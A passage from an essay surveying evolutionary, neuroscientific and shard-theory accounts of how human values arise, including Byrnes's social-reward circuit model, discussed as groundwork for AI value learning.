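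Even so, the sibling research avoids the mistake in the simple story about sugar, because the theory includes the circumstances that strengthen or weaken the drive, rather than just the claim that people love their siblings. Lieberman and colleagues can predict which siblings people are likely to feel most strongly about, and explain why two people with the same psychology feel differently. They still cannot predict much about one particular person, because a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in generosity. The rest depends on other things, presumably including what the brother or sister is like.

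Cosmides and Tooby (2013) think the human mind is full of specialised systems like this one, each with its own concepts and rules for its own kind of problem. If psychologists could describe all of them this well, they would know a great deal about what people want.

### A definition of human values

In *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, proposes to define human values as the evolved adaptations that people have about outcomes. People who want a machine to learn human values have to tell it what the phrase means, and Dearnaley wants the definition to come from a science that explains why people have the values they do and when those values are likely to go wrong. Some of these adaptations concern what individuals want for themselves and their families, and others are compromises that allow people to live together. A man might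 want all the money in every bank vault in town, but he also recognises that most of it is not his and that other people will punish him if he takes it. Dearnaley's examples of human values include flowers, parks, comfortable temperatures, honesty, beauty and a limited amount of freedom.

The definition covers only what nearly everyone shares, but it can include rules that depend on circumstances. Suppose that people who grow up when their society is in danger consistently care more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom. That tendency might be an adaptation, and if so, Dearnaley would count the whole rule as a human value. The sibling research describes such a rule, in which everyone has the same mechanism but its effect depends on their childhood.

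Dearnaley compares the result to a *partial ordering*, a ranking that is consistent (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) but does not have to compare every pair of outcomes. For example, a country might have four possible futures: prosperity with loose rules, prosperity with strict rules, famine, and extinction. Nearly everyone would put both kinds of prosperity above famine, and famine above extinction. They disagree about whether loose or strict rules are better, so the partial ordering leaves that pair unranked.

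A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it cannot leave a pair unranked. It fits the partial ordering if its numbers are in the right order wherever the ordering does rank two outcomes. Many functions can do this:

| Utility function | Loose rules | Strict rules | Famine | Extinction | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 10 | 8 | 0 | −100 | Yes |
| U₂ | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | −100 | Yes |
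| U₃ | 8 | 10 | 0 | −100 | Yes |
| U₄ | 8 | 10 | 0 | 100 | No |

Suppose the country now has strict rules and is considering a reform with a 90 per cent chance of leading to prosperity with loose rules and a 10 per cent chance of leading to famine. A machine with U₁ would favour the reform, because the reform's expected utility is 9 and that of keeping strict rules is 8. A machine with U₂ would oppose it, because the reform's expected utility is still 9 but that of keeping strict rules is 9.5. The two machines reach opposite decisions about the risk even though U₁ and U₂ rank all four futures in the same order. A machine with U₃ would also oppose the reform, because U₃ ranks strict rules higher even without the risk of famine.

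The partial ordering is still useful. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and it excludes 22 of them, including every ranking that doesn't put extinction last. It helps much less in choosing among good outcomes. If there were ten kinds of prosperous society instead of two, and people agreed only that all of them were better than famine, 3,628,800 rankings would remain. Dearnaley accepts this limitation. He thinks the clear judgments matter most, above all the one against killing everyone, and he regards the rest as open to choice. He also warns that real human values are fuzzier than any mathematical object, so some utility functions will fit them only awkwardly.

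### What might be on the list

A machine that learns what people want by watching them needs a first guess about their values. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest starting with what humans share with other mammals. They describe human values as a combination of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. They take the mammalian part from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected mammals to become attached to one another would need fewer examples to learn why this was a mistake.

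Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between people and cultures will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, one may like spices and the other noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant will suit them both. This works because the friends want different things. If two brothers both want to run the family firm, they have the same underlying motive, and understanding it better will not let them both be in charge. The seven systems also include rage but not honesty, so they are quite far from what most people would call their values. Sarma and Hay do not claim that mammalian values are the same as human ones. They leave the rest to cognition and culture, where much of the difficulty lies.

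Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains more generally how simple drives could develop into something like human values. He borrows the idea of a "vicarious selector" from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. A vicarious selector is a built-in reaction that stands in for natural selection, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has added further selectors that correct some of the mistakes of the earlier ones. For example, an animal that can imagine the pain of touching a thorn bush can avoid it without having to get hurt first. In humans, the later additions include beliefs, reasoning and social norms.

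These stand-ins are much like the rewards that went with fitness, but the layers help explain how a person can want a thing and also wish not to want it. In Heylighen's view, each stand-in deals with its own kind of problem, and they never combine into a single score. When they conflict, something like a discussion takes place in the brain. He argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function for real life, because too many considerations interact and people are unaware of most of their own values. If he is right, we might know very well how human values arose and still be unable to list them all.

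Evidence from many cultures supports the moral part of the list. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Using the mathematics of games in which everyone can gain, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing things fairly, and respecting other people's property. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as good. They then searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies in six regions, drawing on more than 600 sources, according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the descriptions almost always mentioned the predicted behaviours and were uniformly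 positive about them.

This agreement is impressive, but it does not establish that the seven rules are adaptations. People in every society have to divide food and settle quarrels, and intelligent people might arrive at similar rules without inheriting them. Curry and colleagues allow for this when they call the solutions biological and cultural, whereas Dearnaley's definition requires adaptations. The agreement also does not show what to do when the rules conflict. Everyone in a country may believe in both family loyalty and fairness and still disagree about what a judge should do when her brother is on trial.

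Curry's list may also be incomplete. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Opposition to sibling incest, for example, is not on the list, although Dearnaley thinks it is one of the cases in which human intuitions are clearest.

Natural selection may even preserve moral disagreement. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) starts from a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who trace moral judgements to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the paper's model, pairs of people play simple games that affect their fitness. Each player tries to maximise their fitness payoff plus a moral bonus, such as a reward for equal outcomes. A moral principle is stable if people who hold it do at least as well as everyone else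 when a few people with a different principle appear. Every game had at least two stable principles, so people with different moralities could live side by side indefinitely. Some stable principles did not make the population better off. The model is very simple, and its basic version assumes that players can see each other's principles. But if it is even roughly right, a complete theory of how morality evolved might predict disagreement on some of the questions that people most want answered.

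### Tribalism and dominance

People have some evolved motives that few would want a machine to serve. A reader of Dearnaley's post pointed to ambition, hierarchy and dominance, and added that evolved values are likely to be tribal, since concern for all humanity is a "late and strange development". Evolutionary theory gives good reasons to expect such motives. Heylighen argues that animals competing for scarce resources evolved a drive to get as much as they could, and that the same instinct leads people to compete for wealth, power and status. Loyalty also seems to weaken as groups get larger. An earlier study listed in the supplement by Curry and colleagues found at least moderate loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83 societies, but to the wider society in only 60 of 84.

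The definition works fairly well for dominance, because it counts only what nearly everyone agrees on. A hundred men may all want to be chief, but each wants the position for himself, so they do not agree on who should have it. They may well agree, though, that they do not want a tyrant.

Tribalism is harder to exclude, because a great majority can share a tribal wish. Nine tenths of a country might want to drive out the other tenth. One could count only what nearly everybody in the world wants, including the victims, and Dearnaley does intend to include everyone. He grants that a tribe on the savannah was a small group, but argues that in a connected world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should treat the whole species and its pets as their tribe. The reader replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now.

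Dearnaley may well be right about what is prudent, but his argument relies on the danger of extinction and on people's ability to think about it. He wants them to correct their evolved attitude. He calls the old assumption about the size of a tribe maladaptive, but correcting it would not always increase fitness, since a tribe that takes its neighbours' land without starting a nuclear war might leave more descendants. Most readers will agree with the moral decision to count everyone equally, but they will not have got it from evolutionary psychology.

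### Explanations that come too easily

Dearnaley admits that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test, and says that much of the field consists of plausible guesses. The sibling research shows that some such hypotheses can be tested. The theory predicted a detailed pattern that rival explanations do not easily produce, and other researchers replicated the finding. But siblings are an unusually good subject, because biologists already knew why kinship mattered, the cues were easy to ask about, and families differ enough to allow comparisons. It is hard to think of an equivalent test for an evolutionary explanation of the love of truth.

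Even with siblings, evolutionary explanations can be too flexible. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the reverse of one of the original findings. The years that participants had lived with a same-sex sibling affected their disgust and moral judgement, but the years with an opposite-sex sibling did not show this pattern. The paper suggests an evolutionary reason for this result too: the participants' same-sex siblings were sisters, who risk more from a pregnancy than brothers do. Sznycer and colleagues also tested whether seeing one's father care for a baby served as a cue. It might have helped children tell full siblings from half-siblings, but it would have been less reliable than the maternal cue, because men sometimes unknowingly raise other men's children. They found no effect. They properly presented this part of the work as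 exploratory, but the theory could have explained either result.

Another difficulty is that preferences that fit evolutionary theory may come from culture. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that a large sample of people chose between pairs of incestuous situations much as the theory of inclusive fitness predicts. The paper acknowledges that the data do not show whether an evolved mechanism or cultural norms produced the choices.

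Dearnaley can reply that he is offering only a definition and a starting point, and that researchers, helped by very capable AI, can fill in the details later. This is reasonable, since we often know what we are looking for before we find it. His definition, however, makes people's values depend on facts about the distant past. If psychologists proved that the love of music was a by-product of adaptations for speech, people would have no less reason to care about music. Dearnaley could extend the definition to cover everything that people's adaptations lead them to care about, including by-products. But then a machine could find out that people value music by asking them, and the evolutionary history would only explain why they do.

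### Wants that harm their owner

The case Dearnaley himself finds hardest is the love of sugar and fat that gives some people diabetes or heart disease. He considers what a machine trying to serve human values should do about it. The machine could respect the want and let people eat themselves to death, act on the wants people would have if they had evolved for the modern environment, look for a compromise, or develop better versions of the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic. Dearnaley says evolutionary psychology does not really answer the question, because its predictions are best when a species is in balance with its environment, and humans currently are not.

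The second option looks like an evolutionary answer, and it gives sensible advice about sugar. But people who had evolved for the modern environment would differ from us in other ways too. They would probably have little interest in contraception, and the men might be eager to donate sperm. Hardly anyone would accept these changes as a correction of their values. Overeating and contraception can both reduce fitness, so to tell them apart we have to know what people would endorse. Most people who use contraception are glad they did, while most people with diabetes wish they did not have it.

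Fitness is an even worse guide for one person. A woman of 75 who has diabetes and loves cake will have no more children whatever she eats, and her diet may make no difference to her grandchildren. Her doctor would like her to stop eating cake. She might agree because she wants to see her granddaughter grow up, or she might say that she would rather keep the cake and have fewer years. A psychologist can explain why she finds cake so hard to resist, which may help her if she decides to give it up, but the explanation doesn't determine whether she should.

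Moral feelings raise the same problem. In the study by Lieberman and colleagues, how wrong some people thought incest was between consenting people they did not know depended partly on how long they had lived with a brother or sister. Someone who learns this about his own opinion might trust it less, since his childhood has nothing to do with those people. Or he might decide that the opinion is correct and that his childhood helped him to see it. He could accept this explanation, which is one of the best evolutionary explanations of a moral judgement, and still not know which conclusion to draw.

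Dearnaley's own answer begins with what societies already do. They let people do as they like when little is at stake, and use warning labels, nagging and shame when more is. He says most people want some of this, because they like sugar but do not want to die. In difficult cases, he would have the machine discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He adds that the ability to question one's wants is an adaptation, so the answer still comes from evolved human nature.

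That may be true of the ability, but it does not give us the conclusions people will reach by using it. The ability to do arithmetic also depends on an evolved brain, but we cannot use biology to work out 17 times 23. If the machine has to ask people what they think after reflection, then their reflection determines the answer. Dearnaley had offered his proposal as an alternative to Yudkowsky's older idea of coherent extrapolated volition, but another reader noticed that this brings the two close together. Dearnaley largely agreed, and said it would be more accurate to call his proposal an addition to that idea.

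## The view that values can be traced to rewards built into the brain

Lieberman and colleagues tested their theory of sibling recognition without having to identify the nerve cells involved. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, would rather start with the nerve cells. He thinks the brain has a reward function made up of dozens of built-in drives, and that compassion, spite, friendship and the sense of justice develop from these drives and what people learn from them. If neuroscientists could write down the reward function, researchers would have to guess less about how ancient foragers lived.

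In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first posted in 2024, last revised in May 2026), Byrnes argues that an explanation of a social drive should be nearly as explicit as a computer program, fit everyday behaviour, make evolutionary sense and correspond to real groups of neurons. Rewards such as sugar are fairly easy to explain in this way, but it is much harder to explain how a reward with fixed wiring could depend on a friend's unhappiness. Byrnes took up the problem because someone might eventually build an AI that learns as the brain does, and would then need to know how people come to care about one another.

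### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with more or less random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the reward function, and genes specify its wiring in detail. For example, a girl's brainstem can respond to sugar from the day she is born, but it never learns what an ice-cream van is, which her cortex has to learn.

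In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. This would explain how a man who walks to the bakery every morning comes to love the walk. It also implies that his love should fade if the rewards stop, because the brain keeps learning. If he still loves the walk ten years after the bakery has closed, then according to the theory another reward must be sustaining that love, such as the exercise or the neighbours he meets.

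Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's division a "remarkable synthesis" of the research, but the claim about random connections is contentious. A cortex that has to learn everything is hard to reconcile with the specialised systems that Cosmides and Tooby describe. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that genes influence many specific human traits. However, experience shapes even basic vision. In 1966, Segall and colleagues reported how people in 16 societies saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw an illusion. People who grow up among square corners may learn to see lines differently. This is evidence that the visual system adjusts to its surroundings, but it could do that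 without starting from random connections.

### What genes cannot locate

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has described the main obstacle to any theory of built-in social rewards. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree as it learns, but nobody can tell before training where in the network the concept will be or how the network will encode it. The engineers therefore cannot write a program in advance that rewards the AI when it thinks about trees.

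Turner argues that genes can connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, because the retina's cells are in a predictable place. They cannot connect anything to the concept of death or of a friend, because people learn these concepts after birth, and the concepts form in different places and patterns in each person's cortex. Turner infers that people have no built-in circuit that detects when they are thinking about their families, planning to cheat on a partner or talking to someone of higher status. On this view, strong feelings about such things must come from simpler rewards combined with learning.

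This is a problem for the theory of sibling recognition. To use the sight of his mother nursing a baby as a cue, a boy has to recognise her, and his genes do not contain a picture of her. Yet the survey results suggest that people do use this cue. One of Turner's readers proposed that the brain stores the face it sees most often in early childhood and connects that face to reward. Genes could certainly produce this, but the result would be a detector for one face, not a connection to the learned concept of a family.

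Genes could specify a connection to the concept of a person if concepts formed in predictable positions relative to one another, for example if the cortex always learned edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third. Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else in relation to their other concepts. A circuit that relied on the usual position would miss it. If that circuit were the reason people cared about each other, people born blind would not care about others, but they do.

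A reader objected that researchers know where activity occurs in a blind person's brain but not how it corresponds to the brain's computations. The objection is fair, but it mostly shows how little anyone knows. A clearer limit is that the argument from blindness applies only to circuits that find a concept by its position. Another reader suggested that genes could encode a few rough features of a tree, and that the connection could go to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. This would work wherever the neurons were. Turner replied that such schemes often sound plausible but fail when people try them.

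Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some such method at below 4 per cent. He raised this personal guess to 8 per cent after a conversation with a colleague, then lowered it to 3 per cent because of a 1950s dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements they had made in the egg. Turner has since helped to develop *shard theory*, which explains a person's values by their history of reward. Byrnes agrees that genes cannot locate learned concepts directly, but he thinks they can build a brain that will find the right ones itself.

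### Detectors for spiders, snakes and people

Byrnes's answer starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to simple patterns of shape and movement. A spider detector, for example, will respond to some centipedes and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, since they mate, fight, huddle and care for their young without mistaking other species for their own. In humans these detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking.

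The evidence on spiders and snakes supports built-in detectors better than a ready-made fear. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory were not afraid of snakes but quickly learned to fear them after watching other monkeys panic at one. Michael Cook and Mineka then edited videos so that a monkey appeared to panic at either flowers or a toy snake. Monkeys that watched the snake version learned to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers. In 2017, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reported that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. Wider pupils are a sign of arousal, which may be interest rather than fear. A likely explanation is that people and monkeys are born with a tendency to notice such shapes, which makes it easy for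 them to learn to fear them.

A detector in the brainstem could direct attention in this way without any access to the concept of a spider. But people also get nervous when someone tells them that there is a spider behind them, and no detector can respond to that. Byrnes's second ingredient is a set of *short-term predictors*, which he places mainly in and around the amygdala. They learn by *supervised learning*, meaning that they make a guess, receive the right answer and correct themselves. A predictor guesses from activity in the cortex how strongly the brainstem is about to react. In its simplest form, the correction is

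new guess = old guess + η × (actual reaction − old guess)

Here η is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. After a few encounters, the predictor responds to the word "spider", to cobwebs and perhaps to the cellar stairs, and its output alone can set off the reaction. It only has to learn which patterns of activity tend to come before the reaction, not what those patterns mean.

Such a predictor might learn to trigger fear in response to whatever the person happened to be thinking about when the spider appeared. Byrnes's third ingredient, involuntary attention, makes this less likely. When the detector responds, the eyes turn towards the spider and the cortex has to think about it instead of, say, dinner. A reader asked why someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike does not become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that she would become slightly more nervous of them,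 though probably too little to notice, and said she would notice if spiders jumped out of five different exercise bikes in a few months. He says this matches his own experience, which is not very strong evidence.

### A friend's pain

Suppose Anna's friend Tom burns his hand on a pan. Anna is not hurt, so it is not obvious why a reward function built into her brain should respond. Byrnes's explanation begins years earlier, when Anna was learning about her own pain.

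Whenever Anna stubbed her toe, she paid attention to her body. Her cortex gradually formed a concept of pain, and a predictor learned to associate activity in this concept with real displeasure in the steering part of her brain. In Byrnes's model, this predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body. Anna also learned from watching herself and other people that someone in pain tends to yelp and pull away.

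Now Tom yelps. A voice detector in Anna's brainstem responds and sets off what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*. She turns towards Tom and thinks about him. For a fraction of a second, the reflex also draws her attention away from her own body. Her concepts of bodily feelings then no longer have to match what she feels, so they fit her thoughts about Tom instead. Because she associates yelps with pain, her concept of pain becomes active.

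The predictor gives its learned response to this concept. Byrnes proposes that its signal then passes through a gate that opens only during the social attention reflex, so any signal that gets through concerns someone else. The steering part cannot represent what a pan is or who Tom is, but it now receives a signal that tracks how Tom seems to be feeling, without any gene having to specify where the concept of another person's pain would form.

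Two more signals determine what Anna's brain does with this information. One represents how far she regards Tom as a friend or an enemy. It depends partly on experience, since people who bring her good things tend to become friends. The other is her level of arousal, which represents how much is at stake for her in dealing with him. A rough formula for the result is

reward = g × a × f × p

The gate, g, is 1 during the reflex and 0 otherwise, a is arousal, f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, which is negative for pain. In an invented example, Tom's pain is −6 and Anna's arousal is 0.5, so her reward is −3 and his pain is unpleasant for her. If he were an enemy, her reward would be +3, and she would enjoy his accident. If he were a friendly boss whose moods mattered more to her, her arousal might be 1 and her reward −6. Byrnes's circuit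 is more complicated, and he describes even that as oversimplified.

Anna can then learn from the reward. The idea of Tom in pain becomes unpleasant to her, and fetching him cold water seems a good idea. The reward can also come from thought alone, as when she hears a week later that the burn has become infected. *Social drives 1* explains that this matters because, if a spider were unpleasant only while visible, the easiest remedy would be to close one's eyes. The predictors prevent this by producing real reward signals in response to what a person believes.

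The model implies that social drives respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience. It is true of Anna, but many people keep promises to the dead, who feel nothing. Byrnes would have to explain this indirectly, perhaps through people's memories of the dead or the opinions of the living.

He regards the detectors and predictors as well established and feels "pretty good" about the parts of the model that involve attention. He considers the circuit that turns another person's feelings into reward much more speculative.

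### Sympathy and approval

The same circuit could produce quite different motives, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you. *Social drives 1* names each combination.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want your friend to be happy | Approval reward: you want your friend to think well of you |
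| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want your enemy to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes it pleasant both to relieve a friend's suffering and not to know about it. Anna could feel better by helping Tom, by leaving the kitchen, or by persuading herself that he was making a fuss about nothing. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that they also come to see those who suffer as enemies or as less than human because this makes the suffering easier to bear. He is puzzled that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that they do so partly out of love or anxiety, and partly because they like to think of themselves as people others would admire.

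According to Byrnes, the desire for approval needs no extra circuit. The social attention reflex is especially active when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. You therefore receive a lot of reward when others are pleased with you in particular, and you learn to seek it. The reward is larger when more is at stake. Byrnes's nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes now thinks that whose approval people want depends more on arousal than on admiration, his earlier explanation, since a boss can be intimidating without being especially admirable.

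Byrnes doubts that compassionate people care the most about approval, even if one circuit produces both motives. He suggests that the difference depends on when the circuit is most active. A woman who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision, but reacts strongly when they look at her, will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will learn to want approval more than she wants others to be happy. Byrnes therefore expects people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion. He has not checked this, but it would be fairly easy to test.

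The two rewards can conflict. Sympathy alone might tempt someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks most people don't want to do this because the desire for approval usually wins. In his view, people reason about morality by considering various thoughts and noticing which ones seem appealing, and the appeal comes largely from these two rewards. Endorsing a wish on reflection would then be another result of the reward function rather than an independent judgement.

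Even if this is correct, knowing the reward function would not be enough to predict what people endorse. Byrnes accepts that the norms people follow to win approval can be almost arbitrary. People tend to adopt the values of those they respect, whether they respect pacifists or warriors. Other drives, such as the dislike of pain, bias norms in one direction, but too weakly to prevent religious fasts or painful initiation rites. With a complete description of the approval drive, we could predict that Anna wants her friends to think well of her. To predict what she will do about it, we would also need to know who her friends are and what they admire.

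### Older circuits and imprinting

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Turner exaggerated the problem. Animals sought food and avoided danger long before any had a cortex, so evolution had already produced circuits that kept hunger, temperature and many other bodily variables within bounds. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these circuits and learned to predict them, which tied its concepts to the body from the start. When someone thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a knife, the old fear circuits become active, and the person plans to avoid him. The cortex connected the concept of a dangerous man to fear while learning to predict the body, so genes do not have to locate that concept.

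Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked what evidence there was that they gave genes access to abstract concepts. He also did not see how they would help explain love for one's family. Kulveit's account is strongest for fear and hunger, which have obvious effects on one's own body. It is less clear how a friend's pain would connect to such effects. Byrnes also uses concepts of bodily feeling to link the two parts of the brain, so his model may be a more detailed version of Kulveit's idea rather than an alternative.

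Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy develop in a similar way to imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a simple detector for large things that move nearby, which in nature are nearly always its parents. The detector picks out the right learned circuit, which becomes much better at recognising the parents and then takes over from the detector. If the first large moving thing is a human or a glider, the chick follows that instead. For empathy, the simple detectors would respond to facial expressions, tone of voice, blinking and the size of other people's pupils.

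A theory like this should predict mistakes, and Cannell lists several. People are aroused by pictures, siblings raised apart may be attracted to each other, and people get angry at objects that cannot intend harm. He also suggests that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it uses to represent someone, which depends on familiarity. This fits the finding that years of living together affect how people feel about siblings, but it does not explain why that effect nearly disappears in people who had the maternal cue.

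Byrnes doubts that built-in reactions to facial expressions are the main explanation of empathy, because people born blind seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that if fleeting expressions set off strong reactions many times a day, people would become good at noticing them, and most people are not. These points are evidence against faces as the main cue, but weaker evidence against Cannell's theory as a whole, since a blind child can still hear when somebody is upset.

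### Does empathy need a special circuit?

Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a brain that learns about rewards may develop empathy without any special circuit. Nobody can experience every situation, so the brain must estimate how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Learning entirely separate concepts of one's own pain and other people's would be wasteful. If Anna sees Tom in pain, her cortex will therefore represent his pain much as it represents her own, and his pain will evoke some of the displeasure she has learned to expect from hers.

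Millidge's theory predicts that people will feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and that species with a similar brain design will show some empathy too. He cites findings that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also cites findings that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, and that they refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat.

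*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) replies with an example about food. Tofu looks like feta, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but the first bite will show whether that is right. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but would learn within five minutes that other people's hugs do nothing for her.

The formula for the short-term predictors shows why. Suppose Anna at first expects 0.5 units of pain when she sees Tom hurt, but never feels any. With a learning rate of 0.1, her expectation falls to 0.45 after the first time and to about 0.06 after the twentieth. If the learning rate is zero whenever she is thinking about Tom's feelings, her expectation stays at 0.5. The spillover that Millidge describes can therefore last if something protects it from correction, as Byrnes's circuit is designed to do.

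Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He explains this as a precaution that takes little effort. If a movement at the edge of vision has a 2 per cent chance of being a punch, it is worth tensing one's stomach fifty times to be ready for the one real blow, so the brain is under little pressure to unlearn the habit. This may explain a flinch, but people go to far more trouble than that for a friend. In later comments, Millidge came quite close to Byrnes's position, allowing that the brain might use the spillover as raw material, with some further mechanism turning it into real reward for friends and the reverse for enemies.

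Kulveit expects empathy without a special reward for a different reason, because the easiest way to predict other people is to simulate them with one's own brain, and the simulation produces some of the same feelings. But simulating a feeling does not determine how one reacts to it. A reader described winning a game at the last minute, imagining his opponent's dismay and chuckling.

Another possibility is that children learn to be kind because the people they depend on treat them better when they are nice, and the habit might last into adulthood. Byrnes replies that people drop most habits as soon as their circumstances change. Usefulness alone also does not seem to turn a habit into a moral rule. Using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea, he points out, but nobody thinks it is immoral not to use one.

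In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) simulated an agent that plans only for its own predicted internal state and gets no reward for its partner's welfare. Merely observing the partner did not lead the agent to help, but adding a channel that made its own state depend on its partner's did. This result fits Byrnes's claim that information about others does not produce concern by itself. It cannot show whether evolution built such a connection into people or whether they learn it.

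### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have good evidence for some parts of these theories. The brainstem processes sights and sounds, and the hypothalamus of a mouse contains identifiable groups of cells involved in caring for its young, so it is reasonable to look for other social drives there. Brain scans also show that watching someone in pain tends to activate regions that are active during one's own pain. Millidge and Byrnes would both expect this, since both think that the two experiences share concepts, so the scans don't favor either theory.

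Millidge also describes a study that recorded magnetic signals from the brains of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Their brains first responded to the pain of people on both sides, then responded less to the other side's pain and more to their own side's. Millidge takes this as evidence that empathy comes first and people learn to suppress it. The result fits Byrnes's model about equally well, because the brain could register that someone is in pain before the signal for friend or enemy takes effect.

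Experiments on rats are also ambiguous. Byrnes cites a study by Márquez and colleagues (2015), in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and one by Bartal and colleagues (2014), in which rats freed only those trapped rats they were friendly towards. The second result seems to reflect a signal that marks another rat as friend or enemy. But Byrnes notes that rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, in which case they could help without representing its feelings.

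Nobody has yet found the social attention reflex or its gate. Byrnes once leaned towards placing the reflex in the middle of the hypothalamus and now leans slightly towards the sides, though he says he is guessing. To find it, he proposes starting with a known detector, such as the one for faces, tracing which groups of cells receive its signals, and studying those groups one at a time. A complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain would make this easier, and he expects one within years.

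If the search succeeded, researchers could switch the detectors and the reflex off in some animals from birth and in others only as adults. The three theories suggest different results:

| Theory | Switched off in adulthood | Switched off from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: the reflex opens a gate every time | Concern for others largely stops | Concern for others hardly develops |
| Cannell: simple detectors train a learned circuit, which replaces them | Little changes | Concern for others develops badly or attaches to the wrong things |
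| Millidge: learning is enough to produce basic empathy | Little changes | Basic empathy still develops |

The experiment would be difficult to interpret if the animals stopped noticing one another. Researchers would have to check that the animals could still tell their companions apart and predict their behavior. They would also need a sign of distress that the animals had learned to recognize, because an inborn reaction to squeaks could be mistaken for concern about another animal's pain.

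## The view that values come from each person's history of reward

Turner argued that genes cannot attach a reward directly to a learned concept such as a friend. If he is right, people must come to care about their friends through experience. In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, proposed *shard theory* to explain how. They assume fairly simple built-in rewards and a brain that learns from them, and attribute most of the rest to a person's experiences. Two girls with the same built-in rewards could grow up to care about quite different things if one spent her childhood among horses and the other among musicians.

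### From a joke to loyalty

A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile produces a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Computer scientists use the term *credit assignment* for working out which thoughts led to the reward.

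Anna's friendship with Tom, who burned his hand on the pan, might have developed like this. In her first week at a new job, the only free seat in the canteen is next to him. She makes a joke about the soup, he laughs, and his laughter is rewarding. Her brain strengthens the thoughts she had just before, about that table and that joke. So far she has only a weak habit tied to one place. She is a little more likely to sit there the next day, but she would not think to ring Tom on a Saturday.

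Over the next year, Tom helps her move house and they go walking together, and she finds both rewarding. The canteen table has little to do with these rewards, but Tom is there every time, so thoughts about him are strengthened most. The influence now becomes active whenever she thinks of him.

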